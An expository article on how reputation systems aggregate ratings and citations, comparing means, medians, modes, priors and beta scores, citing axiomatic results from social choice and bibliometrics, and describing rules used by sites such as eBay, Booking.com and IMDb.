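# Reputation scores as aggregation functions: turning citations and ratings into reputations

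## What a reputation score is computed from

A reputation system collects many evaluations of a person, product or organisation and condenses them into one result that strangers can use. Travel sites and online marketplaces do this with customers' ratings, and universities do it with citations, the references that one scholarly paper makes to another. Computer science, economics and bibliometrics (the quantitative study of publications and citations) each have their own literature on such systems. Much of the theory they share comes from social choice, the study of how a group turns individual opinions into one collective decision.

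Garcin, Faltings and Jurca (2009), in *Aggregating Reputation Feedback*, collected hotel reviews from a popular travel site in July 2007. Guests gave each hotel an overall rating from 1 to 5, and the site ranked each city's hotels by the arithmetic mean of these ratings. A site could also aggregate the same ratings in other ways. When the researchers re-ranked the Boston hotels by the median, the middle rating, a hotel moved by nearly eight places on average. In New York, switching from the mean to the mode, the most frequent rating, moved hotels by about seventeen places.

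A scholar's citations raise the same difficulty. Waltman and van Eck (2011), in *The inconsistency of the h-index*, compare two scientists with seven papers each. X's papers have 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2 citations; Y's have 6, 6, 6, 6, 3, 3 and 3. Y ranks higher by total citations, 33 to 29, but X ranks higher by the number of papers with at least five citations, 5 to 4.

In both cases somebody has chosen a mathematical function. Its input is a profile, the full list of evaluations, or grades, that a rated party (the hotel or the scholar) has received from raters (the guests or the citing papers). An aggregation function assigns a result to every possible profile, including profiles that nobody has yet received, so we can compare functions by the results they give for invented cases. In *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009)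 distinguish this function from the algorithm that computes it and the network that distributes the results. They argue that the function sets an upper bound on how well the whole system can resist attack.

### Three kinds of input

The simplest profile is a list of grades from many raters. The grades must share an ordered scale, which can take many forms. *Reputation assessment* (Taylor, Barakat and colleagues, 2018) describes systems that record an interaction as 1 for success or 0 for failure, systems with five verbal grades from "very bad" to "very good", and systems that accept any number between −1 and 1. Designers also decide whether to allow negative grades. A system that accepts only praise is immune to smear campaigns, as Hoffman and colleagues point out, but its honest members cannot mark down someone who promotes himself falsely.

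A citation profile lists an author's papers from most to least cited. Each paper's citation count acts as its grade. Unlike in the hotel case, the grades have no maximum, and the length of the list depends on how many papers the author writes.

A citation profile is itself a summary. The underlying data are a network of papers linked by citations, and the profile records only how many citations each paper receives. Macé (2017), in *Measuring Influence in Science*, describes what this leaves out. A citation from a paper that nobody cites counts the same as one from a paper with 100 citations, and a paper with 100 citations gets the same credit whether one author or a hundred wrote the citing papers. No measure computed only from the profile can account for these differences.

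The remaining kind of input is a reputation graph, a network that records who evaluated whom. Each arrow from one member to another is an evaluation, so the raters are also rated, and the weight of an evaluation can depend on the reputation of the member who gave it. The standard cases in *Reputation Systems* (Tennenholtz, 2012) are web pages that link to one another and traders who report on one another.

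Suppose that, in a group of three members, a evaluates b and b evaluates c. If the evaluations are praise, c ranks first, because b supports c and a supports b, while nobody supports a. If they are complaints, a ranks first, because nobody complains about a. Then b ranks last, because the complaint against b comes from a, the most reliable member, and c ranks second, because the complaint against c comes from the discredited b. A list of grades that left out who gave them could not separate b from c, since each has one complaint.

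### Scores, rankings and badges

An index gives each rated party a number, while a ranking gives only the order of the parties. Any index produces a ranking, but many indices produce the same one, because a ranking depends only on which of two numbers is larger. Bouyssou and Marchant (2014) state in *An axiomatic approach to bibliometric rankings and indices* that applying a strictly increasing function to every value of an index leaves its ranking unchanged.

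Total citations and the square root of total citations rank authors identically. An author with 400 citations scores above one with 100 on either index, by 400 to 100 or by 20 to 10. Both indices therefore produce the same shortlist, but they divide money differently. If a university splits a fund between these two authors in proportion to the index, the more cited author gets 80 per cent under total citations and 67 per cent under the square root. Statements such as "twice as good" also require more than a ranking. Waltman and van Eck (2009), in *A Taxonomy of Bibliometric Performance Indicators Based on the Property of Consistency*, argue that such statements make sense only for linear indices, where the score of two merged records equals the sum of their separate scores. Total citations meet this condition, but their square root does not.

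Some systems publish a badge instead of a numerical score. Garcin and colleagues mention eBay's "power seller" label and the karma levels of the news site Slashdot, which run from "terrible" to "excellent". A badge has only a few possible values, so it hides differences between members at the same level. Designers accept this loss of detail because users find a few fixed categories easier to act on. Hoffman and colleagues describe file-sharing systems that compute a continuous score and then convert it to a yes or no. They also distinguish systems with one global score per member from systems in which each member has a personal view of all the others.

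### The basic axioms

An axiom, in this literature, is a condition on the function's behaviour across profiles. Five of them recur throughout the theory.

*Anonymity* means that the score does not depend on which rater gave which grade. If Anna gave a hotel 5 and Ben gave it 2, the score stays the same when they swap grades. The plain mean satisfies this, but a mean that gives recent reviews more weight does not if Anna reviewed the hotel in March and Ben in June.

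*Neutrality* is the same requirement for the rated parties. If two hotels swap their entire lists of grades, their scores must swap too. A site that added half a star for hotels that pay it a commission would violate neutrality.

In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, Balinski and Laraki (2007) study methods that turn a table of grades, with a row for each competitor and a column for each judge, into results. They add three conditions to anonymity and neutrality. Better grades must not lower a competitor's result, and must raise it if every judge's grade improves. A competitor with the same grade from every judge must receive that grade. A competitor's result must not depend on the grades of the others. They prove that a method meets all five conditions exactly when it applies the same aggregation function to each row separately. This justifies the usual practice of studying one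 hotel's list of ratings on its own.

*Dominance* compares two citation profiles paper by paper, from the most cited down. The profile (10, 4, 1) dominates (8, 4) because each of its top two papers has at least as many citations as the paper of the same rank in the other profile, and it also has a third paper. Dominance is enough to rank these two, but when neither profile dominates the other, as with (10, 4, 1) and (9, 5), the ranking depends on the choice of function. Bouyssou and Marchant note that one can always get from the weaker profile to the dominating one by adding uncited papers and then adding citations.

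A function is *monotonic* if it respects dominance, so it never ranks (10, 4, 1) below (8, 4). Ties are allowed. For example, counting papers with at least five citations is monotonic, even though it gives both records a score of 1.

A score satisfies *independence* if adding the same new paper or grade to two records never changes their order. Total citations satisfy it. If scientists X and Y each add a paper with eight citations, their totals rise from 29 and 33 to 37 and 41, so Y stays ahead. The mean fails independence, since a hotel with a single 5 ranks above a hotel with nine 4s, but if one guest gives each of them a 1, their means become 3.0 and 3.7 and the order reverses. The h-index, the best-known single-number measure of a scholar's record, also fails.

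It is debatable whether that failure is a fault. Waltman and van Eck, who call independence "consistency", consider it a natural and highly desirable property and its absence a serious shortcoming in an index of total performance. Bouyssou and Marchant find independence sensible but describe a case against it. If two authors have a few papers each and one has a slight edge, adding a very large number of identical papers to both might dilute the edge until a tie seems fair. That argument allows for a tie, but it doesn't support a reversal, which is what happened to the two hotels.

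### Total and average performance

As the hotel example suggests, one must decide before choosing any axioms whether the score should measure how much a record contains or how good its typical entry is. Bouyssou and Marchant compare two authors who both have ten papers with 20 citations each, but one also has an eleventh paper that nobody has cited. Both have 200 citations in total, but the author with the uncited paper averages about 18 per paper, while the other averages 20. One may read the uncited paper as a sign that part of this author's research attracted no attention, and lower the author's score for it. That would violate monotonicity, because the longer profile dominates the shorter one.

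So monotonicity, in the form that bibliometricians use, already favours totals. It requires that a score not fall when an existing entry improves or when a new entry is added, and the mean meets only the first requirement. A hotel with 50 ratings and a mean of 4.5 falls to 4.49 when a satisfied guest leaves a 4. If the system instead counted ratings of 4 and above, that guest would raise the hotel's score, and a guest who left a 3 would leave it unchanged. Garcin and colleagues contrast sites that rank by the mean with eBay, where part of a seller's reputation is a running total that can grow without limit.

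Waltman and van Eck's taxonomy defines the distinction precisely. An index measures total performance if it never scores author A below author B when, for every number i, A has at least as many papers with i or more citations as B. It measures average performance if the same holds for the share of each author's papers with i or more citations. Duplicating every paper in a record, along with its citations, therefore doesn't change the score on an average index. A few indices meet both definitions, such as the citation count of an author's most cited paper, and some published ones meet neither.

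Whether a total or an average is appropriate depends on what the reader wants to know. Waltman and van Eck favour totals for individual scientists, because an average ignores productivity, and averages for journals, because a journal should not score higher just for being large. A traveller who will stay once has little use for a hotel's total satisfaction since it opened, which is why averages dominate on travel sites. For the same reason, independence in its plain form is the wrong test for those sites' scores. The mean does preserve order when two records have the same length, since adding the same grade to both raises their sums equally and keeps their lengths equal. Waltman, van Eck and colleagues, in *Towards a new crown indicator* (2010), therefore define consistency separately for total and average indicators.

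### What an axiomatic characterisation proves

An axiomatic characterisation is a proof that only one function, or one family of functions, has a given list of properties. Bouyssou and Marchant prove that ranking authors by number of papers is the only ranking that meets four conditions. The ranking must be monotonic, must not place all authors level, must satisfy independence, and must satisfy "One Is One", which means that any two authors with a single paper each are equal, whatever their citations.

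Some author with one paper must rank above an author with none; otherwise no paper would be worth anything, and by independence all authors would tie. By One Is One, every author with one paper then ranks above an author with none, and all one-paper authors tie with one another. By independence, swapping one paper for another in a longer record also leaves an author's position unchanged, and adding any paper improves it, so the ranking depends only on the number of papers.

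Both added conditions are needed. Total citations satisfy independence but violate One Is One. An index that gives 1 to everyone who has published anything, and 0 to everyone else, satisfies One Is One but violates independence. To determine the index as well as the ranking, Bouyssou and Marchant also require a score of zero for an author without papers and equal steps between neighbouring levels. Even then the index is unique only up to multiplication by a positive constant, just as the same length can be given in metres or centimetres.

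The theorem lets readers judge the rule of counting papers by judging its conditions, but it doesn't prove that anyone should use the rule. A reader who finds One Is One absurd therefore has a precise reason to reject the rule. Macé deliberately uses the method to argue against a class of measures. He lists five independent properties and proves that a measure of authors' influence that ignores names has all five exactly when it depends only on the citation profile. He finds two of the properties appealing, for instance that an author's own reference list should not affect the author's score. He finds the other three objectionable, including the one that makes all citing papers interchangeable, so he sees the theorem mainly as a case against all measures that depend only on the citation profile.

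A characterisation also brings in no evidence about the world, so it cannot show that citations track quality or that a high score predicts good work. Bouyssou and Marchant concede that their analysis does not address what they call "bibliometric nightmares": differences between fields, the length of careers, and papers with several authors.

### How the problem differs from an election

The axioms come largely from voting theory, but the analogy with voting fails when items have different numbers of ratings. In Macé (2015), *Voting with Evaluations*, every voter in a fixed electorate grades every candidate, so all candidates have equally many grades and the sum and the mean always elect the same winner. The two can disagree when one hotel has 40 reviews and another has 4,000.

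In an election or a jury, the same people judge everyone, so a severe judge who marks each skater one point lower shifts all the means equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Garcin and colleagues observe that most users of review sites submit only one review, so severe guests may rate one hotel and lenient guests its neighbour, and no individual rater has compared the two. These raters are also not a random sample, because leaving a review takes effort, and many who make that effort have an extreme opinion or an ulterior motive. Some exaggerate to move the score, which the literature on strategy-proof rules addresses.

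A reputation graph differs even more from an ordinary election, because the voters and candidates are the same people. A common requirement in voting theory is that adding a candidate should not reverse the order of two existing ones. Tennenholtz argues that any reasonable reputation system should violate this requirement, because the newcomer also rates others, and those ratings are new evidence about the existing members.

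Finally, rated parties routinely shape their own profiles, whereas candidates do not write their own ballots. An author decides how many papers to publish and whether to split one into two. A seller can discard a bad profile by opening a new account. The score that a function assigns to an empty profile is therefore an important design choice. Garcin and colleagues summarise research on easily replaced online pseudonyms, which concludes that newcomers must start with the lowest possible reputation.

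## Averages, medians, counts and priors for online ratings

Rating sites use a few simple rules to turn lists of stars into scores, and these rules can give conflicting results even for very short lists. Suppose hotel A has the ratings 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, and hotel B has 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3.

B has a higher arithmetic mean than A (3.8 to 3.4), but A has a higher median and mode (5 to 4 on both). In a list of even length, the lower median is the smaller of the two middle ratings.

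Both verdicts are defensible. The median reflects that most of A's guests were delighted, but it would still be 5 if the two unhappy guests had each given a 4. The mean depends on how bad each complaint was, so it suits a traveller who wants above all to avoid a terrible night. But a mean of 3.4 doesn't show that nobody found A middling.

Sites that collect praise and complaints use other rules. To apply them to the hotels, we count a 4 or 5 as positive, a 3 as neutral and a 1 or 2 as negative, and we write P and N for the numbers of positive and negative ratings. Some rules also include a prior, which adds a few imaginary ratings to every list. In the table, n is the number of real ratings, the prior-weighted mean adds m = 10 imaginary ratings of C = 4, and the beta score adds one imaginary positive rating and one imaginary negative rating.

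| Rule | Formula | Hotel A | Hotel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | sum / n | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Median | middle rating | 5 | 4 |
| Mode | most frequent rating | 5 | 4 |
| Running total | P − N | 1 | 4 |
| Percentage positive | P / (P + N) | 60% | 100% |
| Prior-weighted mean | (mC + sum) / (m + n) | 3.80 | 3.93 |
| Beta score | (P + 1) / (P + N + 2) | 0.57 | 0.83 |

The plain mean is the most familiar way to aggregate ratings. In 2026, Google still scores a business by the average of all its Google ratings. Garcin and colleagues wrote in 2009 that every review site they knew of used the mean.

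### Giving recent ratings more weight

The more ratings a hotel has, the less a new one tends to change the mean. If a hotel has n ratings with mean M, a new rating r changes the mean by (r − M)/(n + 1). A hotel with 1,000 ratings and a mean of 4.5 loses less than 0.004 when a guest gives it a 1, so its mean can stay high for a long time after a new owner ruins it.

A time-weighted mean gives each rating r a weight w that falls with the rating's age. The score is the sum of w × r over all ratings, divided by the sum of the weights, so the order of the ratings now matters. If each rating counts half as much as the one after it, hotel A scores 1.9 when its two ones are its latest ratings and 4.6 when they are its oldest. With the same weights, hotel B scores between 3.5 and 4.0 in any order.

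In January 2025 Booking.com began giving recent reviews more weight in its hotel scores. It had previously used the plain mean of the past three years' reviews, and many hoteliers felt that their scores barely responded when their hotels improved. Mellinas, Di Nolfo-Aiassa and Martin-Fuentes (2025), in *The weight of a review*, worked out the new weights from 74,882 reviews of 100 Spanish hotels. Reviews from the last twelve months make up 85 per cent of the score, those from the year before 10 per cent, and those from the year before that 5 per cent. If a hotel gets the same number of reviews each year, a new review counts about two and a half times as much as under the plain mean, and 17 times as much as one from the oldest year.

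Most of the Spanish hotels' scores nevertheless moved by less than 0.1 on a ten-point scale. A Booking.com manager similarly said in Hospitality Net's *Booking.Yeehaw! Riding the Booking.com Ranking Reshuffle Rodeo* that about half of all properties saw no change and only 4 to 5 per cent moved by more than a couple of tenths. This is unsurprising, since the weights affect a score only where one year's guests were happier than another's. Mellinas and colleagues warn that the weighting also makes a fake review count for more while it is new.

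In 2015, Amazon replaced the unweighted average with a machine-learning model, according to GeekWire's *Amazon changes its influential formula for calculating product ratings*. As of 2026, Amazon says that newer reviews and reviews from verified buyers carry more weight. It does not say how much more, so shoppers cannot recompute a product's score from its ratings.

### Totals and percentages

Auction sites used counts instead. According to Yahoo's *What are ratings and feedback?*, each praise on Yahoo Auctions in 2003 added 1 to a member's score, each complaint subtracted 1, and a neutral comment changed nothing. Only the latest rating from each user counted, so a friend could not add a point with every sale. According to *How does feedback work?*, Trash Nothing also subtracts negatives from positives, and it shows the percentage of positive feedback from the last year beside the total.

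The percentage positive is needed alongside the total because the total grows with the volume of trade. A seller with 1,000 positive and 100 negative ratings has 900 points, and ranks above a seller with 800 positive ratings and no negative ones. The percentage positive reverses the order, since the first seller has 91 per cent and the second has 100. But a seller with a single positive rating also has 100 per cent.

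Neither the net total nor the percentage of positive comments shows when the complaints came in. O'Reilly's *Diplomacy and Feedback*, a guide to eBay, compares a seller who has 140 positive and 3 negative comments with one who has 612 and 2. The second seller has a higher net total (610 to 137) and a higher percentage (99.7% to 97.9%). A buyer might still prefer the first if both complaints about the second came in the past week.

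eBay now puts a percentage below the seller's name and, in brackets, the number of buyers who have left feedback, according to eBay's *Seller ratings*. The percentage covers only the last twelve months and leaves out neutral ratings and a buyer's repeat purchases within a week, as Web Retailer's *eBay Feedback* explains to sellers. eBay describes a score of 99.5 per cent as the share of buyers with a positive experience among all who left feedback, which cannot be quite right if neutral ratings do not count.

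Neutral ratings can make a large difference. The auction site Catawiki uses the same formula, and its *How is my feedback score calculated?* gives an example with 142 positive, 13 negative and 17 neutral ratings. The score is 142/155, or 91.6 per cent. Including the neutral ratings in the denominator would lower it to 82.6 per cent. Catawiki shows no score until a seller has at least five ratings.

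eBay has also begun to fill in ratings that buyers never gave. Only about one buyer in three leaves feedback, by eBay's own figure in cllct's *eBay aims to boost seller trust with Automated Feedback feature*. Since 2025, under eBay's *Updates to Feedback* for British sellers, the site has entered a positive rating itself when a tracked order arrives on time and the buyer neither complains nor leaves feedback. eBay's *Feedback policy* brought the practice to Australia in March 2026. Suppose that 33 of a seller's 99 buyers leave feedback, and that 30 of them are positive and 3 negative. The score is 91 per cent. If the other 66 orders all qualify for an automatic positive, it becomes 97 per cent, although no buyer has changed their mind.

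### Small samples and priors

A café with a single rating of 5 has a higher mean than a café with 100 ratings that average 4.8, yet few people would trust the first score more. Switching to the median does not help, because both cafés have a median of 5. At most 20 of the 100 ratings can be below 5 if they average 4.8.

The usual remedy is a prior. Adding ten imaginary ratings of 4 to each café's real ones gives the first a score of (40 + 5)/11 = 4.09 and the second (40 + 480)/110 = 4.73. The first café would need 27 ratings, all of them 5, to overtake the second. The score is a weighted average of the item's own mean and the prior value C, with weights n/(m + n) and m/(m + n), where n is the number of real ratings and m the number of imaginary ones. The mean and the prior count equally when n = m.

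The site has to choose both m and C. WOT, a service that scores websites and companies out of 100, adds ten reviews of 50 to every list, according to its *Biased Average*. A company with a single review of 100 therefore scores about 55, and a company with a single review of 0 scores about 45. IMDb used a far heavier prior for its list of the 250 top-rated films. *imdb top*, a small software project, reproduces IMDb's explanation, which set m at 25,000 votes and C at the average vote across all titles.

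IMDb uses a different method, which it keeps secret, for the ordinary rating beside each film. The film analyst Follows, in *How one-star and ten-star votes break IMDb's user score*, compared the official ratings of 73,000 films with the 85 million votes behind them. The official rating is below the arithmetic mean for almost four films in five. For *The Goat Life*, however, the official rating is 7.1 and the mean is 5.7. A prior could raise the score that far only if C were above 7.1, so IMDb is probably also discounting some of the votes.

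The weight of a prior can grow with the site. BoardGameGeek adds imaginary ratings of 5.5 to every game, and in *Reverse engineering BoardGameGeek ranking part 2*, Recommend.Games deduced that their number is the total of all ratings on the site divided by 10,000. That came to about 1,729 when the site had 17.3 million ratings. A game with 5,000 ratings that average 8.0 scores 7.58 with 1,000 imaginary ratings and 7.36 with 1,729. An old game that gets no new ratings therefore drifts down the ranking as the site grows.

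Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, derive a prior from probability theory. They treat each transaction as a trial that goes well with some unknown probability p. Before any evidence, every value of p is equally likely. After P good and N bad outcomes, the beliefs about p follow a curve called the beta distribution, whose average is (P + 1)/(P + N + 2). Seven good outcomes and one bad give 8/10, or 0.8. The most likely value of p is the curve's peak, 7/8, which is the plain percentage positive, although Jøsang and Ismail describe the average as the most likely value. They also rescale the score to run from −1 to 1, as (P − N)/(P + N + 2), which gives 0.6 here.

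Their system accepts partial satisfaction, so a mediocre transaction can count as half a positive and half a negative. Ten mediocre transactions then give the same score as five excellent and five terrible ones. The system can also discount old feedback by multiplying the old totals by a "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1 before adding each new rating. A factor of 1 preserves everything, and 0 leaves only the latest rating. With a factor of 0.9, the totals can never add up to more than 10, so even a seller with a flawless record can't score above 11/12, or about 0.92.

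The beta score starts newcomers at 0.5, which conflicts with the advice to start them at the bottom. A seller with more bad outcomes than good scores below 0.5 and would gain by opening a new account. A designer could lower C, but honest newcomers would then start with a bad score. Miller, in *Bayesian Average Ratings*, suggests keeping the prior neutral and changing how the site sorts items. Those with many ratings rank close to their expected rating, and those with few rank somewhat below it because their estimates are less certain.

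Some scores include more than ratings. According to *Your TrustIndex*, the review site Hellopeter combines a star average, a prior-weighted average and the speed of a company's replies. A company that never replies gets 70 per cent of the credit given to one that replies within eight hours.

### What changing the rule did to hotel rankings

Garcin and colleagues tested the mean, a time-weighted mean, the lower median and the mode on 66,306 hotel reviews. The reviews covered the 100 most-reviewed hotels in each of Las Vegas, New York and Sydney, and 66 hotels in Boston. The time-weighted mean used only the order of the reviews, not their exact dates, and its weights fell from nearly 1 for the newest review to 0.1 for the oldest.

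Across the four cities, a hotel's rank under the median differed from its rank under the mean by an average of 10.5 places. The average difference from the ranking by mean was 13.4 places for the mode and 3.0 for the time-weighted mean. Two random orderings of 100 hotels differ by about 33 places per hotel on average, so switching from the mean to the median moved hotels about a third as far as shuffling them would have.

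The researchers then counted how often a hotel's rank was more than two places from its final rank as the reviews came in. The median was the most stable rule in Boston and Sydney, the mode in New York, and the time-weighted mean in Las Vegas. The plain mean was the least stable everywhere except Las Vegas, where the mode did worse. Garcin and colleagues use stability to measure how informative a ranking is, since travellers book using the current ranking but stay months later. But stability is weak evidence of that, because a rule that gave every hotel a 4 would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

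In the last test, reviews of 5 were added to one hotel at a time until its rank changed. The table gives the average number of fives added and the average number of real reviews per hotel.

| City | Reviews per hotel | Time-weighted mean | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 84 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| Las Vegas | 280 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 40.6 | 23.9 |
| New York | 291 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
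| Sydney | 36 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Part of the gap between the mean and the median comes from how the study broke ties, so the gap may be less decisive than it looks outside Sydney.

### How much of this is tie-breaking?

The median of a list of star ratings can take only five values, so at least 20 of 100 hotels in a city must share the same median, and probably far more do. Garcin and colleagues ordered tied hotels by their number of reviews, so their "median ranking" consists of a few large blocks of hotels, each sorted by popularity.

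That affects the injection test, because every added review also raises the hotel's review count. Suppose a hotel with a median of 4 and 120 reviews ranks just below another with a median of 4 and 125 reviews. Six added reviews would lift it past its neighbour, whether they were fives or ones, as long as its median stayed at 4. The table therefore partly measures the gaps in review counts between neighbouring hotels, which have nothing to do with how well the median resists false ratings. The stability test has a similar problem, since the order of hotels by number of reviews tends to change slowly. The study does not report how many hotels tied.

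*Rating Aggregation in Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Garcin, Faltings and colleagues, 2009), a companion study on films, does vary the tie-break. It used 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. A program predicted each person's rating of a film from the ratings of the 20 people with the most similar taste, then recommended the films with the highest predictions. The researchers checked how many of these were among the person's actual favourites.

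When ties went to the film with more ratings, 31 per cent of the median's recommendations were favourites, compared with 10 per cent of the mean's. When ties went to the less controversial film, meaning the one whose median would be harder to shift, the median's share fell to 23 per cent. So the tie-break explains a good part of the median's lead, but not all of it. The researchers concede that favouring films with many ratings makes recommendations accurate but less valuable, because popular films are a safe guess.

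The tie-break mattered even more for the mode. The researchers added 144 fake users who gave high ratings to chosen films. The mode resisted these ratings best when ties went to the film with more ratings, but did poorly when they went to the less controversial film. The median did well either way. But all these results come from a method that pools the ratings of similar people. When the program compared similar films instead, the mean was only about 2 per cent worse than the median, and the fake users affected both about equally.

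Both studies also omit a prior-weighted mean. A plain mean can rank a film first because one similar viewer loved it. Breaking ties in favor of the film with more ratings partly solves this small-sample problem for the median, so a fairer comparison would give the mean a prior.

A later comparison also favours rules that return whole grades. *Mathematical Modeling of Product Rating* (2013) used data from TripAdvisor, Amazon and eBay to estimate how many ratings an item needs before its aggregate is reliable. Under the mean, more than 99 per cent of the items on each site needed over 800 ratings. The majority rule, which picks the most common grade, needed fewer, but its task is easier. It only has to identify the most common of a few grades, while a mean that ranks hundreds of hotels has to be accurate to a fraction of a star.

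### The breakdown point

Garcin and colleagues also make a theoretical case for the median. The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of the ratings that someone must control to move the result to any value they like. On a scale without limits, a single rating can move the mean to any value, so the mean of n ratings has a breakdown point of 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows. The median's is one half, the highest possible, because nobody can tell the genuine ratings from the false ones once the false ones are in the majority.

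Star ratings are bounded, so a single fake cannot move the mean of a long list much. Lowering the mean of n ratings from M to T takes at least n(M − T)/(T − x) added ratings of value x. For a hotel with 100 ratings and a mean of 4.5, it takes 17 one-star ratings to reach 4. According to Garcin and colleagues, moving the median takes 101, one more than the number of genuine ratings. That many are needed only when the genuine ratings agree or when the attacker wants a result outside their range.

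Suppose instead that a hotel has 51 fives and 49 fours. Adding two ones moves the lower median from 5 to 4, but the mean only from 4.51 to 4.44. Adding two fours would have the same effect on the median and would not look suspicious. Adding 97 more ones to the first two leaves the median at 4 but lowers the mean to 2.76. The median's breakdown point of one half guarantees that it stays between the lowest and highest genuine ratings while those ratings are in the majority. A small attack can still succeed if the middle of the list is close to the boundary between two grades. If the hotel had 90 fives and 10 fours, it would take 80 added ones to lower its median.

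The study also gives the mode a breakdown point of one half, but that figure again assumes that the genuine ratings agree. A hotel with 34 fives, 33 fours and 33 ones has a mode of 5. One more 1 creates a tie between 1 and 5, and under the study's rule the smaller value wins, so a single review lowers the hotel's score from 5 to 1.

Another advantage of the median is that raters who want a particular score gain nothing by exaggerating. Garcin and colleagues recommend the median or the mode for helping people choose, but add that a score raters can move easily may be better for making owners keep up their standards. For example, if a hotel's pleased guests all give 5 and the rest give 1, a decline from 90 pleased guests in 100 to 55 lowers its mean from 4.6 to 3.2 but leaves its median at 5.

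## Axioms for combining grades

Worked examples show how the rules for ratings differ, but not which one a site should use. Social choice theorists try to answer this with axiomatic characterisations. For graded evaluations, these lead to two families of rules. One adds up the grades, and the other picks a single grade by its position in the ordered list.

### Rules that add

Macé (2018) considers a fixed group of voters who each grade every candidate on the same scale. A rule ranks all the lists of grades that a candidate could receive. The rule is additive if some function, val, gives each grade a value and the list with the larger total ranks higher. The function must rise with the grade and be the same for every voter, but is otherwise unrestricted. For example, val might give "fair" 1, "good" 2 and "excellent" 10.

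Two named members of this family are range voting and evaluative voting. Range voting adds grades from a continuous scale between 0 and 1. Evaluative voting uses a finite scale, numbers the grades 1, 2, 3 and so on from the bottom, and adds those numbers. With two grades, it becomes approval voting, where the candidate with the most approvals wins. When every hotel has the same number of ratings, ranking by mean stars is equivalent to evaluative voting.

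For the continuous scale, Macé starts with anonymity and three further axioms:

- *Strong Pareto*: if every voter grades X at least as high as Y, and somebody grades X higher, then X ranks above Y.
- *Continuity*: very small changes in the grades cannot overturn a clear ranking.
- *Separability*: if a voter gives two candidates the same grade, it makes no difference to their order which grade that is.

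With three or more voters, a rule satisfies all four axioms exactly when it is additive. Separability is the axiom that requires summation. It closely resembles independence, but involves replacing a shared grade rather than adding one.

The proof finds the value of each grade by comparing pairs of votes. Separability lets us ignore all but two voters, because the others can give both candidates identical grades. We set val(0) = 0 and val(1) = 1, then look for the grade z such that two voters who both give z are exactly as good for a candidate as one who gives 0 and one who gives 1. The value of z must then be one half. The grade that balances 0 and z in the same way has the value one quarter, and repeated halving gives the values of as many grades as we like. Continuity determines the rest. Macé compares this to finding how the mass of an uneven stick is distributed by cutting it where the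 two pieces balance, and then cutting each piece again. The rest of the proof shows that values found from pairs of voters also rank longer lists correctly.

The theorem leaves val open, and the choice of val can matter more than the decision to add. One rule that Macé discusses compares two candidates' worst grades first, then their second worst, and so on. It is said to describe fairly well how journal editors treat referees' reports. On a finite scale, this rule is equivalent to adding values. With three referees, the verdicts reject, major revision, minor revision and accept can be given the values 27, 36, 39 and 40 respectively. A paper with three verdicts of major revision then gets 108 and ranks above a paper with two accepts and one reject, which gets 107.

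To single out range voting, where a grade's value is the grade itself, Macé adds two axioms about ties. *Contraction invariance* means that two tied candidates stay tied if all their grades shrink by the same factor. *Symmetry invariance* means that they stay tied if every grade x becomes 1 − x, so that votes for a candidate and votes against count alike. Adding the squares of the grades satisfies the first axiom but violates the second. Under that rule, the grades 0.6 and 0.8 tie with 1 and 0, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. When every x becomes 1 − x, the first pair becomes 0.4 and 0.2, whose squares add up to 0.2, and the second becomes 0 and 1, whose squares add up to 1.

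### Stars and equal steps

Online ratings use only a few grades, and separability is weaker on a finite scale. Together with anonymity and strong Pareto, it still guarantees an additive rule when there are at most three grades, but not when there are four. Macé gives a rule for two voters that satisfies all three axioms and ranks the grades (2, 2) above (1, 3), (1, 4) above (2, 3), and (3, 3) above (2, 4). No additive rule can produce these rankings, because the three winning pairs would need a larger total value than the three losing pairs, and both sets contain one 1, two 2s, two 3s and one 4.

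Macé therefore uses a stronger axiom for finite scales. *Compensation* means that if one voter raises a candidate's grade by one step and another lowers it by one step, the candidate's position does not change. Evaluative voting is the only rule that satisfies compensation and strong Pareto. It is also the only rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and the condition that two candidates keep their order when one voter raises both their grades by one step.

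Under the compensation axiom, one guest raising a rating from 4 stars to 5 offsets another lowering a rating from 2 to 1. Anyone who thinks the drop from poor to awful matters more than the rise from good to excellent must reject this axiom, and with it the assumption that the steps between stars are equal. They can still accept separability and add up the ratings after giving the stars unequally spaced values.

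### Grades as words

Balinski and Laraki object to adding grades at all. In their framework a grade belongs to a common language, an ordered set of words or marks that all the judges understand in the same way. "Very good" is better than "good", but the language does not define the distance between them. Adding grades therefore requires assigning them numbers, and the choice of numbers can change the winner.

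Changing the number assigned to a grade can reverse the order of two means. The two hotels with ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 and 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 have means of 3.4 and 3.8. If the site records the top grade as 8 instead of 5, and no guest changes their mind, the first hotel's mean rises to 5.2 while the second's remains 3.8. Any number above 5.67 for the top grade would also reverse the order. The medians go from 5 and 4 to 8 and 4, so the first hotel stays ahead by that measure.

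Balinski and Laraki turn this into a condition called language-consistency. For any continuous, increasing translation of the grades into new ones, translating and then aggregating must give the same result as aggregating and then translating. They prove that, among continuous grading rules that meet their basic conditions, only the order functions satisfy it. An order function returns the k-th highest grade, for some fixed k. With five ratings, k = 1 returns the best, k = 5 the worst and k = 3 the median.

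Two other conditions lead to the order functions. Only order functions always return a grade that some rater gave, so a list of fours and fives never produces a 4.3. They are also the only functions whose result doesn't change when a rater's grade moves closer to it. All order functions share the median's advantage against raters who exaggerate.

Star ratings come with numbers, and a guest who sees the digits 1 to 5 may well treat them as evenly spaced. Balinski and Laraki doubt that judges do this in general. They suggest that one more point often represents a much bigger improvement near the top of a scale than in the middle. Whether a site's users space the grades evenly is an empirical question that the theorem can't settle.

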